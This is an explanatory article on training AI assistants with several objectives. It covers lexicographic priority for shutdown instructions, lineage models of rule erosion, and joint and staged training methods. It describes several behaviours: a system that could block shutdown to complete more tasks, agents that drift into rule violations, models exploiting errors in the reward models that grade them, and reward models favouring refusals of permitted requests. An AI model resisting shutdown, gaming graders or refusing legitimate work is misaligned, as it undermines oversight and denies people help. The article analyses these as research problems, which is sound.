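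These results don't show that one rule is better than another in general. The lexicographic algorithms were designed to minimise cost, while RCPO only had to keep it below 10, 5 or 1, depending on the task. LDQN and LA2C had the same priorities, yet one earned no reward in GridNav and the other was among the best. How an algorithm learns a rule can therefore matter as much as the rule. None of the lexicographic algorithms guarantees safe behaviour during training, so a real assistant could disclose private facts before it had learned not to.

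### Shutdown as a top priority

Benavoli and colleagues argue that an instruction to shut down needs lexicographic priority because no fixed bonus for obeying it is large enough. Suppose a system gets 10 points for obeying and 4 points for each task it completes. If blocking the shutdown lets it complete three more tasks, it gets 12 points and does better by disobeying. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it.

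An infinite bonus also fails, because the system would earn it for staying on when nobody had asked it to stop. All its ordinary work would then have infinite value. Infinity plus 4 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the system could not rank good work above bad.

One proposed solution is to rank options lexicographically, first by whether the system follows shutdown instructions and then by the value of its work. Following them must mean shutting down when told to and staying on otherwise, because a system that valued being off would try to cause its own shutdown.

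Developers should build in the priority of obeying shutdown requests rather than rely on a system to learn it from people's comparisons. If the comparisons don't record whether anyone had asked for a shutdown, the system can learn only a general preference for being on or off, depending on which was more common in the data. Even when the data do record the request, there may be too few examples for the system to learn that it should obey regardless of the task.

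The argument for strict priority is strongest when there is no limit on how much work a system might do. If the system could never gain more than 100 points by blocking a shutdown, a bonus of 101 points for obeying would be enough to make it comply. The formal result also assumes that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, although switching off an aircraft's autopilot is very different from switching off a chatbot. Benavoli and colleagues answer that a pilot or some other safe fallback has to be ready to take over.

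A common objection to giving one objective top priority is that lower objectives never have any influence if the system can always do slightly better on the top one. In a version that Benavoli and colleagues raise themselves, a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

The simulations give this objection some support. LDQN was the safest algorithm in GridNav and earned no reward, as the objection predicts when random moves make some risk unavoidable. But LA2C and LPPO had the same priorities and earned the most reward. In Intersection, the lexicographic algorithms failed to reduce collisions but still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues call failing gracefully. So a top priority that an agent never satisfies does not necessarily stop it from learning lower ones,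 at least when the algorithm is imperfect or allows some tolerance.

The objection is strongest when the top priority concerns an outcome. An assistant can never reduce the probability of a leak to exactly zero, but it can always obey a rule against opening a person's medical file. Similarly, the system in Benavoli and colleagues' model can always comply with a shutdown instruction, because it chooses directly whether to shut down. If its priority were instead to minimise the chance of missing an instruction, it might spend all its time checking for one.

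### Trade-offs learned by a lineage of copies

Developers may not know which objective should win in each situation, so they cannot specify a priority or a floor. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao, of Harvard and MIT, study what happens when an environment determines the choice between objectives by rewarding some actions and not others. They model a population of copies of one agent, called a lineage. All the copies face the same situation, and each either completes its task or observes a rule of conduct. For the correspondence assistant, the two actions might be including a private detail that a letter asks for and leaving it out.

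The environment then rewards one of the two actions, and it rewards the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and a share f of the copies choose the task, the average growth in the logarithm of the lineage's size is

log m + 0.8 · log f + 0.2 · log(1 − f)

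This is highest when f is 0.8, so the lineage grows fastest when its choices match the environment's rewards. The table shows the results for other shares. The last column gives the lineage's size after ten generations if it starts at 1, each successful copy leaves two copies, and the environment rewards the task in eight of the ten generations.

| Share of copies choosing the task | How often each copy succeeds | Loss in log growth per generation | Size after ten generations |
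|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 80% | Unlimited | 0 |

With an even split, the lineage's log growth is about 0.19 below that of the fastest-growing lineage, so it falls behind by about 18% per generation. If every copy chooses the task, each succeeds more often, but the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If the environment never rewards the task, the best share of copies choosing it is 0. The same calculation therefore produces a trade-off in some situations and a strict rule in others.

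What helps a lineage grow can differ from what benefits the people it serves. If the woman would want the private detail included in 80% of such letters, and the assistant can't tell which, it serves her best by including it every time. It would then be right 80% of the time, but only 68% of the time if it matched her preferences by including the detail in a random 80% of letters. She might still prefer to leave it out if a wrong disclosure is much worse than a dull letter. Matching protects the lineage from losing every copy at once, but that protection is not one of her objectives.

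The result also depends on how selection works. If each copy faces its own independent judge, the fastest-growing lineage always chooses the task. If the copies share a judgement half the time, the best share of task choices is 88%. If copies that wrongly choose the task keep 10% of their usual offspring, the best share is about 89%, even when every judgement is shared.

The most important assumption for alignment is that the environment rewards what people endorse. If the woman's correspondents gave the rewards and enjoyed gossip, the assistant would learn to gossip. Brennan, Lo and Zhao acknowledge that a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct. They assume that agents cannot influence their judges, and they don't specify whose judgements should count when people disagree. Their model also leaves out the option of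 asking someone, which the assistant would often have.

### Fixed weights and large rewards

Brennan, Lo and Zhao compare two ways of choosing the share f. A fixed linear policy gives constant weights to the task's value, u, and the importance of the rule, v:

probability of choosing the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·u − b·v))

A learned policy counts cases separately for each situation. If it has met a situation n times and the environment rewarded the task k times, then

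probability of choosing the task = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

The added 1 and 2 act as one imaginary case of each kind, so the policy starts by giving each of the two actions 50% weight. Designers can change this starting point by adding more imaginary cases on one side. Selection can produce the same average behaviour without learning if many lineages start with different fixed shares, spread evenly from 0 to 1.

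The simulation covered 144 situations, with u and v each ranging from 0.25 to 3. The simulated people sometimes rewarded the task when v was below 2, but never when v was 2 or more, however valuable the task, so a strict rule applied in 60 situations. The best fixed weights were 2.18 for a and 2.98 for b. At v = 2.5, where the task is never right, a policy with these weights has about a 29% chance of choosing it when u is 3. That probability passes 50% when u is about 3.4 and exceeds 99% when u is 6, so a large enough reward for the task overrides the rule.

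Setting a to zero would stop this, because the policy would ignore the task's value. But the policy would then choose the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always reward it.

After 20,000 generations, or about 139 cases of each situation, the learned policy's loss in log growth was 0.005 per generation, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed weights. It overtook them after about 1,260 generations. The test favors the learned policy, because the simulated people follow a rule with a sharp break at v = 2 that no fixed linear formula can fit. The test also doesn't show that one score per action is too few, because the learned policy can itself be written that way. Its advantage comes from being able to set a different probability in each situation and revise it.

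### How learned conduct erodes

A learned policy responds to its environment, so later training can undo what it has learned. Brennan, Lo and Zhao imagine an agent that starts among people who never reward the task in a given situation, then moves to a sandbox test environment that always rewards it. If the agent has already seen 100 cases that rewarded conduct rather than the task, it starts with a probability of about 1% of choosing the task. After n cases in the sandbox, the probability is (1 + n) / (102 + n), which reaches one half when n is 100.

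Violations start much sooner. The next table assumes that an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy in each case.

| Conduct cases seen first | Sandbox cases until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox cases until a first observed violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

With 1,000 earlier cases, the chance of a violation starts at about 1 in 1,000 and grows by about the same amount with each sandbox case. The total chance therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of sandbox cases, so a hundred times as much good experience delays the first violation by a factor of only about ten. If an evaluator checks 100 copies at once, the first violation appears after about 4 cases per copy, instead of the 37 in the last row.

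These numbers assume the agent weighs all its experience equally. If it instead moves its probability 10% of the way towards each new outcome, it forgets old cases, and half its copies break the rule within seven sandbox cases, however long it spent among people. The experiments on training in stages will show how language models forget.

### When a prohibition does better

A prohibition removes an action, so no later training can bring it back. Brennan, Lo and Zhao treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a learned policy that starts with a strong belief in the rule. They express the strength of that belief as the number of imaginary past cases that rewarded conduct, alongside one imaginary case that rewarded the task.

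The table covers 139 cases of one situation. The middle columns assume that people never reward the task in that situation, and the third column also assumes that a single violation by any of 100 copies ends the whole deployment. In the last column, the designer was wrong, because people reward the task 5% of the time. The deployment then ends if people reward the task and none of the 100 copies has chosen it.

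| Starting belief in the rule | Expected violations per copy, rule correct | Chance of survival if one violation is fatal, rule correct | Chance of survival, rule mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 imaginary case | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 imaginary cases | 0.87 | Below 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 imaginary cases | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If the designer is sure the rule is right, a prohibition does better than learning, and its advantage is greatest when a single violation would be a disaster. If people sometimes want the forbidden action, a flexible learner does far better. In a large deployment, a learner with a very strong belief in the rule still allows some violations, and it adapts so slowly that it is almost as likely as a prohibition to fail if the rule is wrong.

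The penalty for a mistaken prohibition is so severe partly because the model eliminates every copy that refuses a rewarded task. In practice, an assistant that is too cautious often stays in use. Brennan, Lo and Zhao show that if a copy loses only half its offspring for refusing but all of them for breaking the rule, always refusing is best as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. A learner could then follow the rule without exception and drop it only if it estimated that people reward the task more than half the time. This would keep the rule's protection while letting the learner correct a mistaken prohibition.

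Copying out bank passwords is a good candidate for a prohibition on the woman's assistant, since she is unlikely ever to want them in a letter. She may want to tell her doctor or sister about an illness, though, so mentioning illness is a poor candidate.

### Experiments with small neural networks

The counting rule keeps a perfect tally for every situation, but neural networks do not, so Brennan, Lo and Zhao trained small networks in the same 144 situations. Each network received the task's value and the rule's importance, and output the probability of choosing the task. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Some networks trained only on the newest case, while others also replayed cases from their whole history.

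The networks first trained for 20,000 generations with the simulated people, then for 3,000 in a sandbox that rewarded only the task. The sandbox phase included about 21 cases of each situation. The results are averages over five runs. The third column shows the results for a situation with v = 2.5 and u = 6, where the rule is strict and the task is twice as valuable as any in the networks' earlier situations.

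| Network | Loss in log growth before the sandbox | Chance of choosing the task at u = 6 | Violations in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts rewards, full replay | 0.0011 | 9% | 12% after 21 cases |
| Predicts rewards, newest case only | 0.13 | 8% | Over 97% after 3.5 cases |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 1.1 | 69% | None |
| REINFORCE, newest case only | 1.3 | 83% | 100% after 10 cases |

Replay preserved what the networks had learned. The predicting network with full replay behaved much like the counting rule, which had a loss of 0.0048 and a rule-violation rate of 13% after 21 sandbox cases.

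The large losses for REINFORCE need careful interpretation because they measure the growth of a lineage, whereas these networks tended towards always choosing the action people rewarded more often, which makes each copy right as often as possible. Before the sandbox, they also never broke a strict rule in situations they had encountered. The result at u = 6 is more worrying, because a valuable task overrode the rule most of the time even though the networks had encountered no examples of rule-breaking being rewarded.

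Adding an input that showed which situations had a strict rule was meant to help a predicting network without replay, but it made the results worse. At u = 6, the network chose the task 43% of the time with this input, compared with 8% without it.

The networks had only two or three inputs, and a simple formula determined the rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao say the results don't establish that language models learn or forget in the same way, and propose an experiment to test whether they do.

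Replay also preserves bad lessons from earlier training. When the networks started with 2,000 generations in the sandbox, the predicting network with full replay still broke strict rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations with people. The network that trained only on the newest case fell below 10% within about 30 generations.

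## Experiments that train language models on several objectives at once

Brennan, Lo and Zhao's networks only had to choose between two actions, whereas a language model writes whole letters. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what it writes, and most of them affect many kinds of reply. Training a model to write more useful letters can therefore also change how it treats private facts. Joint training is meant to manage such side effects by including all the objectives in the same training stage.

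### From comparisons to a trade-off curve

Joint training experiments usually follow these steps:

1. Researchers collect evidence about each objective separately. People might compare the same two letters once for usefulness and once for privacy, or compare different letters for each.
2. The researchers turn the evidence on each objective into a reward model or a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the language model fits the comparisons.
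3. They choose a rule for combining the rewards or losses, usually a weighted sum.
4. They train the model, then repeat the training with other weights or build one model that accepts any weights.
5. They score the results on new requests and plot each trade-off as a point, with one objective on each axis.

The Pareto-optimal points form an estimated Pareto front, or trade-off curve. If one method's curve lies outside another's everywhere, the first method is better for every trade-off. Researchers often summarise a curve by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the curve and a fixed point with poor scores on both.

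### How one update can help and harm

Training reduces a loss in many small steps. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Each step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. Each objective has its own gradient, so the steps that reduce two objectives' losses may differ.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give an example with two parameters and two prompts. The objectives disagree about which answer is better for each prompt. At the starting point, the gradients of their losses are

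g₁ = (1, −1.76)

g₂ = (−1, 0.24)

If the user gives objective 1 a weight of 0.05 and objective 2 a weight of 0.95, the weighted gradient is

g₀ = 0.05 · g₁ + 0.95 · g₂ = (−0.90, 0.14)

Training subtracts 0.05 times g₀ from the parameters. To find the approximate change in each loss, multiply the matching entries of its own gradient and g₀, add the results, and multiply by −0.05:

change in loss 1 ≈ −0.05 · [1 · (−0.90) + (−1.76) · 0.14] ≈ +0.06

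change in loss 2 ≈ −0.05 · [(−1) · (−0.90) + 0.24 · 0.14] ≈ −0.05

Loss 2 falls from 0.41 to 0.37, but loss 1 rises from 1.41 to 1.47.

Adding 0.05 to each parameter instead would have helped both objectives, lowering loss 1 to about 1.38 and loss 2 to about 0.38. The objectives disagree about both prompts, but each loss falls more on one prompt than it rises on the other. Opposing gradients therefore don't show that a model can't improve on both objectives at once.

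### Ways of combining objectives

The most direct method trains on a weighted sum of rewards or losses. It needs a separate model for every set of weights and has the limits that Skalse and Abate proved for weighted sums. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective DPO, a version without reinforcement learning. It trains on comparisons for one objective and uses reward models for the others to set the target gap in probability between two answers. The better the preferred answer scores on the other objectives relative to the rejected one, the wider the gap.

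Rewarded soups, also from 2023, needs only one model per objective. Ramé and colleagues trained these models from the same starting point and then took a weighted average of their parameters. For a user who wants 80% usefulness and 20% privacy, each parameter would be 0.8 times its value in the usefulness model plus 0.2 times its value in the privacy model. New trade-offs therefore require almost no extra computation, but nobody has trained the blended model on the trade-off it is supposed to provide. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the method assumes that blending parameters will work.

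In the same year, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which treats harmlessness as a constraint. People compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using an adjustable penalty like the one in the simulations. Like the floor on average privacy, this limit applies only to the average, so some answers can still be very harmful.

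Later methods try to produce the whole trade-off curve more reliably or with less compute. Bone soups (2025) merges models that were each trained on a mixture of objectives. Other methods train a single model that takes the user's weights as an input. Panacea (2024) builds the weights into the model's layers, while MO-ODPO (2025) puts them in the prompt. Gradient correction keeps the weighted sum of objectives but changes the update when the objectives conflict.

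### Correcting the gradients

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, corrects gradients and needs no reward model. It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. Among the updates close to the weighted one, that method picks the update that does most for whichever objective would benefit least. The result is

corrected gradient = g₀ + c · (length of g₀) · (direction of p₁g₁ + p₂g₂)

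where c limits the size of the correction, and the method calculates p₁ and p₂ afresh at each step. In the example, p₁ is 0.69, although the user gave objective 1 a weight of only 0.05. RACO prevents this by capping each p at the user's weight. The losses start at 1.41 and 0.41, and then change as follows.

| Method | Losses 1 and 2 after one step | Losses 1 and 2 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.47, 0.37 | 2.87, 0.06 |
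| Correction without the cap | 1.39, 0.39 | 1.77, 0.19 |
| Correction with the cap (RACO) | 1.51, 0.33 | 2.19, 0.12 |

Only the uncapped correction helps both objectives in the first step. RACO's first step is worse for objective 1 than the plain weighted sum, because the capped correction points in almost the same direction as g₀ and mainly makes the step longer. But after 100 steps, RACO has harmed objective 1 less than the weighted sum has. The cap makes RACO follow the user's weights more closely, which somewhat hurts an objective that the user cares little about.

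Chen and colleagues prove that RACO approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and where no small step can improve every objective. Ordinary weighted training aims for the same kind of point. RACO may therefore take a better route or end at a different point of this kind, but it doesn't change what counts as a good compromise. The proof also assumes that each step uses all the data, whereas real training uses small batches.

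Chen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,858 pairs of summaries. People judged which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one always counted as more concise. The researchers compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, a 2025 method that adapts its weights during training. When the two objectives had unequal weights, the other methods generally improved the favoured objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the outermost curve for both models.

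The scores came from 2,000 held-out pairs. A model's score on each pair was the probability it gave the preferred summary, divided by the total probability it gave both summaries. In 60% of the full dataset, the better summary was the longer one, so the quality and conciseness scores for those pairs always add up to 1 and no model can raise both. If the held-out pairs had a similar mix, RACO's joint improvement must have come from the other 40%, where one summary was both better and shorter. RACO seems to have been better at learning what the two objectives had in common, while the conflict in pairs where the better summary was longer stayed as strong as before.

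Another experiment used BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to potentially harmful prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO generally had the better curve across four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared RACO's answers with those of the two rival methods. RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% across 24 comparisons and was below half in six. In those six, the weight on harmlessness was at least 0.5, and RACO tended to be slightly less harmless than the rival methods but considerably more helpful.

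### Choosing which trade-offs to practise

A single model that accepts any weighting of the objectives has to learn the whole trade-off curve, so researchers must decide which weights to train it on. Lee and colleagues tested three fixed ways of drawing weights at random. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

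Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the choice during training. It puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of each request, and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw weights from an adjustable distribution, let the model answer under those weights, and score the answers.
2. Shift the distribution towards weights whose answers had low combined scores.
3. Draw new weights from the shifted distribution and use reinforcement learning to increase the weighted reward.

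In effect, the model maximises its average weighted reward on the distribution that is worst for it. For the second step, Lee and colleagues convert each reward into roughly the share of other answers in the batch that score lower, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate. A low score still doesn't prove that the model needs more training. A good compromise may rank in the middle on both objectives, while an extreme answer ranks near the top when only its stronger objective has any weight. Scores under balanced weights can therefore be low even when no better answer exists.

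Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods, all using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, where they tested eleven sets of weights. The scores are averages over five runs, and the last two columns are in units of weighted reward.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Average score | Score at the worst-served weights |
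|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone soups | At least 18.8 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. Training a separate model for each of the eleven sets of weights took 102 GPU hours, or about nine per model. MAESTRO covered the whole curve in roughly the GPU time needed to train one of those models, and its curve matched or exceeded theirs.

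MAESTRO's advantage disappeared when the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the original post. Its hypervolume was 1.48, compared with 1.47 for bone soups, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs, and both Panacea and bone soups had higher average scores. The two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little conflict to manage. Lee and colleagues also left out one step of bone soups, and their version of MO-ODPO never produced the spread of trade-offs its developers reported. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how MAESTRO compares with either method at its best.

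MAESTRO was trained with the same reward models that graded it, so its scores could have come partly from exploiting errors in those models. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with different reward models. MAESTRO kept its lead, while Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply.

Even so, one example suggests that the scores may not measure harmlessness well. Someone asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also recommends checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, which prevents little harm because hunting deer is legal in many places.

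### Interference inside reward models

Reward models appear to learn this preference for refusals from their data. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons with separate sections for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each of six model designs three times on the helpfulness section, three times on the harmlessness section and three times on both.

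On XSTest, the harmlessness models nearly always chose the refusal, so they were right 99% of the time when the assistant should refuse a request but only 6% of the time when it should respond.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than the specialised ones. The next table shows average accuracy on four sets of paired answers, where guessing would score 50%. The LLMBar tests pair an answer that follows the instructions with one that only looks more helpful.

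| Test | Harmlessness models | Helpfulness models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 18% | 87% | 88% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 16% | 96% | 94% |
| LLMBar, adversarial instructions | 65% | 23% | 22% |
| LLMBar, neighbouring instructions | 74% | 23% | 21% |

On these tests, the mixed models behaved almost exactly like the helpfulness models. They did worse than the best specialist on LLMBar because they got items wrong that the harmlessness models got right. Tanwar and Atanasova measure this by retention, the share of the items answered correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests, but it was only 24% on the LLMBar test with neighbouring instructions.

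They attribute the harmlessness models' success on LLMBar to greater robustness against misleading answers. But the same models picked the worse answer more than 80% of the time on AlpacaEval. A simpler explanation is that the models are biased against elaborate answers, which helps when those answers are misleading but hurts when they are better. If so, the mixed models lost a bias that happened to help on LLMBar, rather than a real skill.

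Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause in individual neurons, the small units whose activity a network combines to produce its score. For each objective, they switched off the 10% of neurons that were most active on its data. Accuracy on harmlessness tests fell by 12 points in the harmlessness models, and accuracy on helpfulness tests fell by 7 points in the helpfulness models. Both kinds of model tended to improve on the other objective's tests, and Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as a sign that the neurons had been suppressing that objective.

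Another possible explanation for these improvements is that removing the selected neurons simply made the models' choices more random. Without those neurons, the harmlessness models rose from 18% to 35% on the easy AlpacaEval test but fell from 74% to 62% on LLMBar's neighbouring instructions. The helpfulness models fell from 87% to 69% on the AlpacaEval test and rose from 23% to 31% on the LLMBar test. All four scores moved towards 50%, the score expected from random choices.

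The evidence about shared neurons is stronger. Nearly half of the selected neurons were the same for both objectives, and they made up less than 5% of the network. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons from a helpfulness model into a mixed model, the mixed model's scores shifted one way. Copying it from a harmlessness model shifted them the other way. This suggests that the two objectives compete for the same parts of the network, though a larger network might have room to keep them apart.

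### Requests that limit the rewards

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trace the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the requests used in training. They sampled up to 64 answers from a model for each dangerous request in a set. More than 30% of the answers received the lowest score on a five-point helpfulness scale, and sampling more answers did not raise the best scores. Training on these answers together with ordinary helpfulness data made the model harmless over 99% of the time. However, its helpfulness win rate stayed at 53–54%, barely above the starting model's 50%, whether they sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers.

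Their method, MORA, changes the requests:

1. Find dangerous requests to which the model's answers are unhelpful on average.
2. Pair each one with an unrelated, harmless request, and have a language model write four messages that naturally combine the two.
3. Sample eight answers to each message, and discard the message if all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe.
4. Keep the message with the largest gap in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and use those two answers as a comparison for DPO.

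For example, someone might ask how to turn a spreadsheet into a PDF and how to get into an ex-partner's email. The best answer explains how to make the PDF and declines to help with the email, so it can score well on both objectives.

Huang and colleagues made 5,856 such comparisons and tested them in both joint and sequential training. The table shows their results, in percentages, for Llama 3 with helpfulness data from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers.

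| Method | Training | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| DPO | Joint | 56.2 | 71.1 | Not an objective |
| Multi-objective DPO | Joint | 69.4 | 75.0 | Not an objective |
| MO-ODPO | Joint | 95.0 | 69.1 | Not an objective |
| MORA | Joint | 96.5 | 79.1 | Not an objective |
| DPO | Sequential | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| OrthAlign | Sequential | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
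| MORA | Sequential | 99.7 | 76.6 | 72.5 |

OrthAlign restricts each objective's updates to directions that should not interfere with the other objectives. MORA outperformed OrthAlign on all three objectives in each of four sequential comparisons, covering two models and two sources of helpfulness data. In one of the four, plain DPO was slightly more helpful than MORA but much less harmless.

The gains may not all come from combining requests. The same safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, selected MORA's training answers and graded the harmlessness of the finished models. MORA also trained on fresh answers from the model itself, while most rival methods used existing ones. A separate ablation gives better evidence that the combined data help. Huang and colleagues kept 10,000 ordinary safety comparisons fixed and added up to 5,000 combined ones. Helpfulness rose steadily to a win rate of about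 73%, with harmlessness above 97%.

### Conflict in the data and in the objectives

MORA's results suggest that better data can remove much of the conflict that these experiments measure. Huang and colleagues tested helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on dangerous ones. The objectives were compatible across the whole test, because a model could do as well as possible on both by answering all the ordinary requests well and refusing all the dangerous ones. Earlier methods made poor trade-offs largely because their models had learned to refuse, or to comply, too broadly.

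But MORA does not resolve a conflict within a single request. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to write to her doctor about her test results and to tell a client that she is away on Thursday. Training on combined requests could teach the assistant to include medical details in the first message and leave them out of the second. If she instead needs a letter asking her employer for a long leave, naming her illness would make the letter more persuasive, but no training data can produce a letter that both names the illness and keeps it private.

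Some of the conflict also depends on how researchers define an objective. In their sampling experiment, Huang and colleagues told the judge to ignore whether the content was illegal or dangerous when scoring helpfulness. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb must then score badly, however considerate it is. If the judge had given credit for offering a safe alternative, it would have found less conflict in the same answers.

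Comparisons between existing answers can also exaggerate the conflict between objectives. In 60% of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the better summary was the longer one, but a skilled editor might write a third that was better and shorter than either. The labels show a conflict within those pairs, but they are weaker evidence that quality and conciseness conflict in general.

None of the four studies measures how much of the conflict comes from the data and how much from the objectives. To estimate this, researchers could keep the requests and the scoring fixed and have skilled writers and several strong models look for answers that do well on every objective. If training on those answers moved the curve outwards, some of the conflict had come from the earlier data. Any trade-off that remained among the best answers would be a better estimate of how far the objectives themselves conflict. Huang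 and colleagues' repeated sampling is a first step, but it can find only answers that one model already tends to give.

### Reading a trade-off curve

Most of the scores in these experiments come from reward models, safety classifiers or language models acting as judges. A curve can therefore move outwards because the trained model has learned to produce responses that these graders score highly, even if those responses are no better. Lee and colleagues' check with different reward models makes this less likely for MAESTRO, but those reward models could share some of the original graders' faults.

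The experiments also involve only two or three objectives. Covering the range of weights in steps of 10% takes 11 sets of weights for two objectives but 92,378 for ten, far too many to test one by one. People may want an assistant to be useful, private, polite, honest and quick all at once, and these results don't show whether any of the methods would work with that many objectives.

The weights can be misleading because their effect depends on the scale of each reward model's scores. If a developer doubled every score from the harmlessness reward model, a setting of 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness would have the same effect as about 89% and 11% on the old scale. A user who asks for 80% harmlessness has no way of knowing this, so the number is not a reliable measure of how much she cares about harmlessness.

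Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a single combined score hides which value a system gave up. In Huang and colleagues' results, for example, multi-objective DPO scored 69.4% for harmlessness and 75.0% for helpfulness, an average of 72.2%. One of their sequentially trained DPO models scored 97.5% and 46.4%, an average of 71.9%. The averages are nearly the same, but the first model is much more harmful and the second much less helpful.

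Hypervolume has a similar weakness because it includes trade-offs that nobody may want. A method could increase its hypervolume by improving only the most extreme settings, and not the balanced ones that most people would choose. Even a perfectly accurate curve would not show which trade-off the woman should choose, and none of these experiments asked users that question.

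## Experiments that train language models on one objective after another

The developers of the woman's assistant could train it first to write useful letters and then to protect her privacy, instead of teaching both together. Developers commonly train language models in stages like these, partly because data for a new objective often arrive after earlier training has finished. Adding a stage takes much less computation than retraining on all the objectives together.

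Training in stages also suits objectives that must be checked in different ways. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nemotron-Cascade* that a simple rule can quickly check the answer to a maths problem, but testing a program means running it, and judging creative writing takes a reward model. If one stage combines all three, the fast checks have to wait for the slow ones. Separate stages avoid this delay and let developers choose different training settings for each objective.

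A later training stage can undo an earlier one. While the assistant trains on privacy, the loss measures only privacy, so an update that makes letters more private lowers the loss even if it also makes them useless. When a model forgets much of what it learned earlier, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One safeguard is replay, which means training again on earlier examples. Replay slowed the loss of learned behavior in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's small networks. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which developers mix a fixed share of first-stage examples into the second stage.

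### Order in time and order of priority

Training a model on an objective last does not give that objective the highest priority. If privacy had lexicographic priority over usefulness, an assistant would protect privacy whenever the two conflicted. If privacy is just the last objective in training, the assistant may still disclose a medical detail, because the final stage may have been too short or had too few examples to outweigh what the model had already learned.

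Developers also order objectives by how training on one affects another, not only by importance. Wang and colleagues trained their model on human preferences first, and then on following precise instructions, such as a word limit. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reversed this order because its developers had found that training on instructions could lower a model's scores for human preference, whereas later training on preferences barely affected how well it followed instructions. They could therefore train on instructions first and raise the preference scores again afterwards. They concluded that the best order depends on how the current model behaves.

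### The case against stages

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO). They argued that training a model with one and then the other is worse than training it with both jointly.

As a simplified example of the problem, suppose that a model has a single parameter, x. The loss for supervised fine-tuning is x², which is lowest at 0, and the loss for DPO is (1 − x)², which is lowest at 1. Each training step moves x a tenth of the way towards the best value for the current objective. Fifty steps of supervised fine-tuning bring x almost to 0, and fifty steps of DPO then take it to about 0.995, where the supervised fine-tuning loss is about 0.99 and the DPO loss is almost 0. Repeating these stages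 only moves x back and forth between values near 0 and 1. If training instead alternates between the objectives at every step, x settles near 0.5, where each loss is about 0.25 and their total is about 0.5, the lowest possible.

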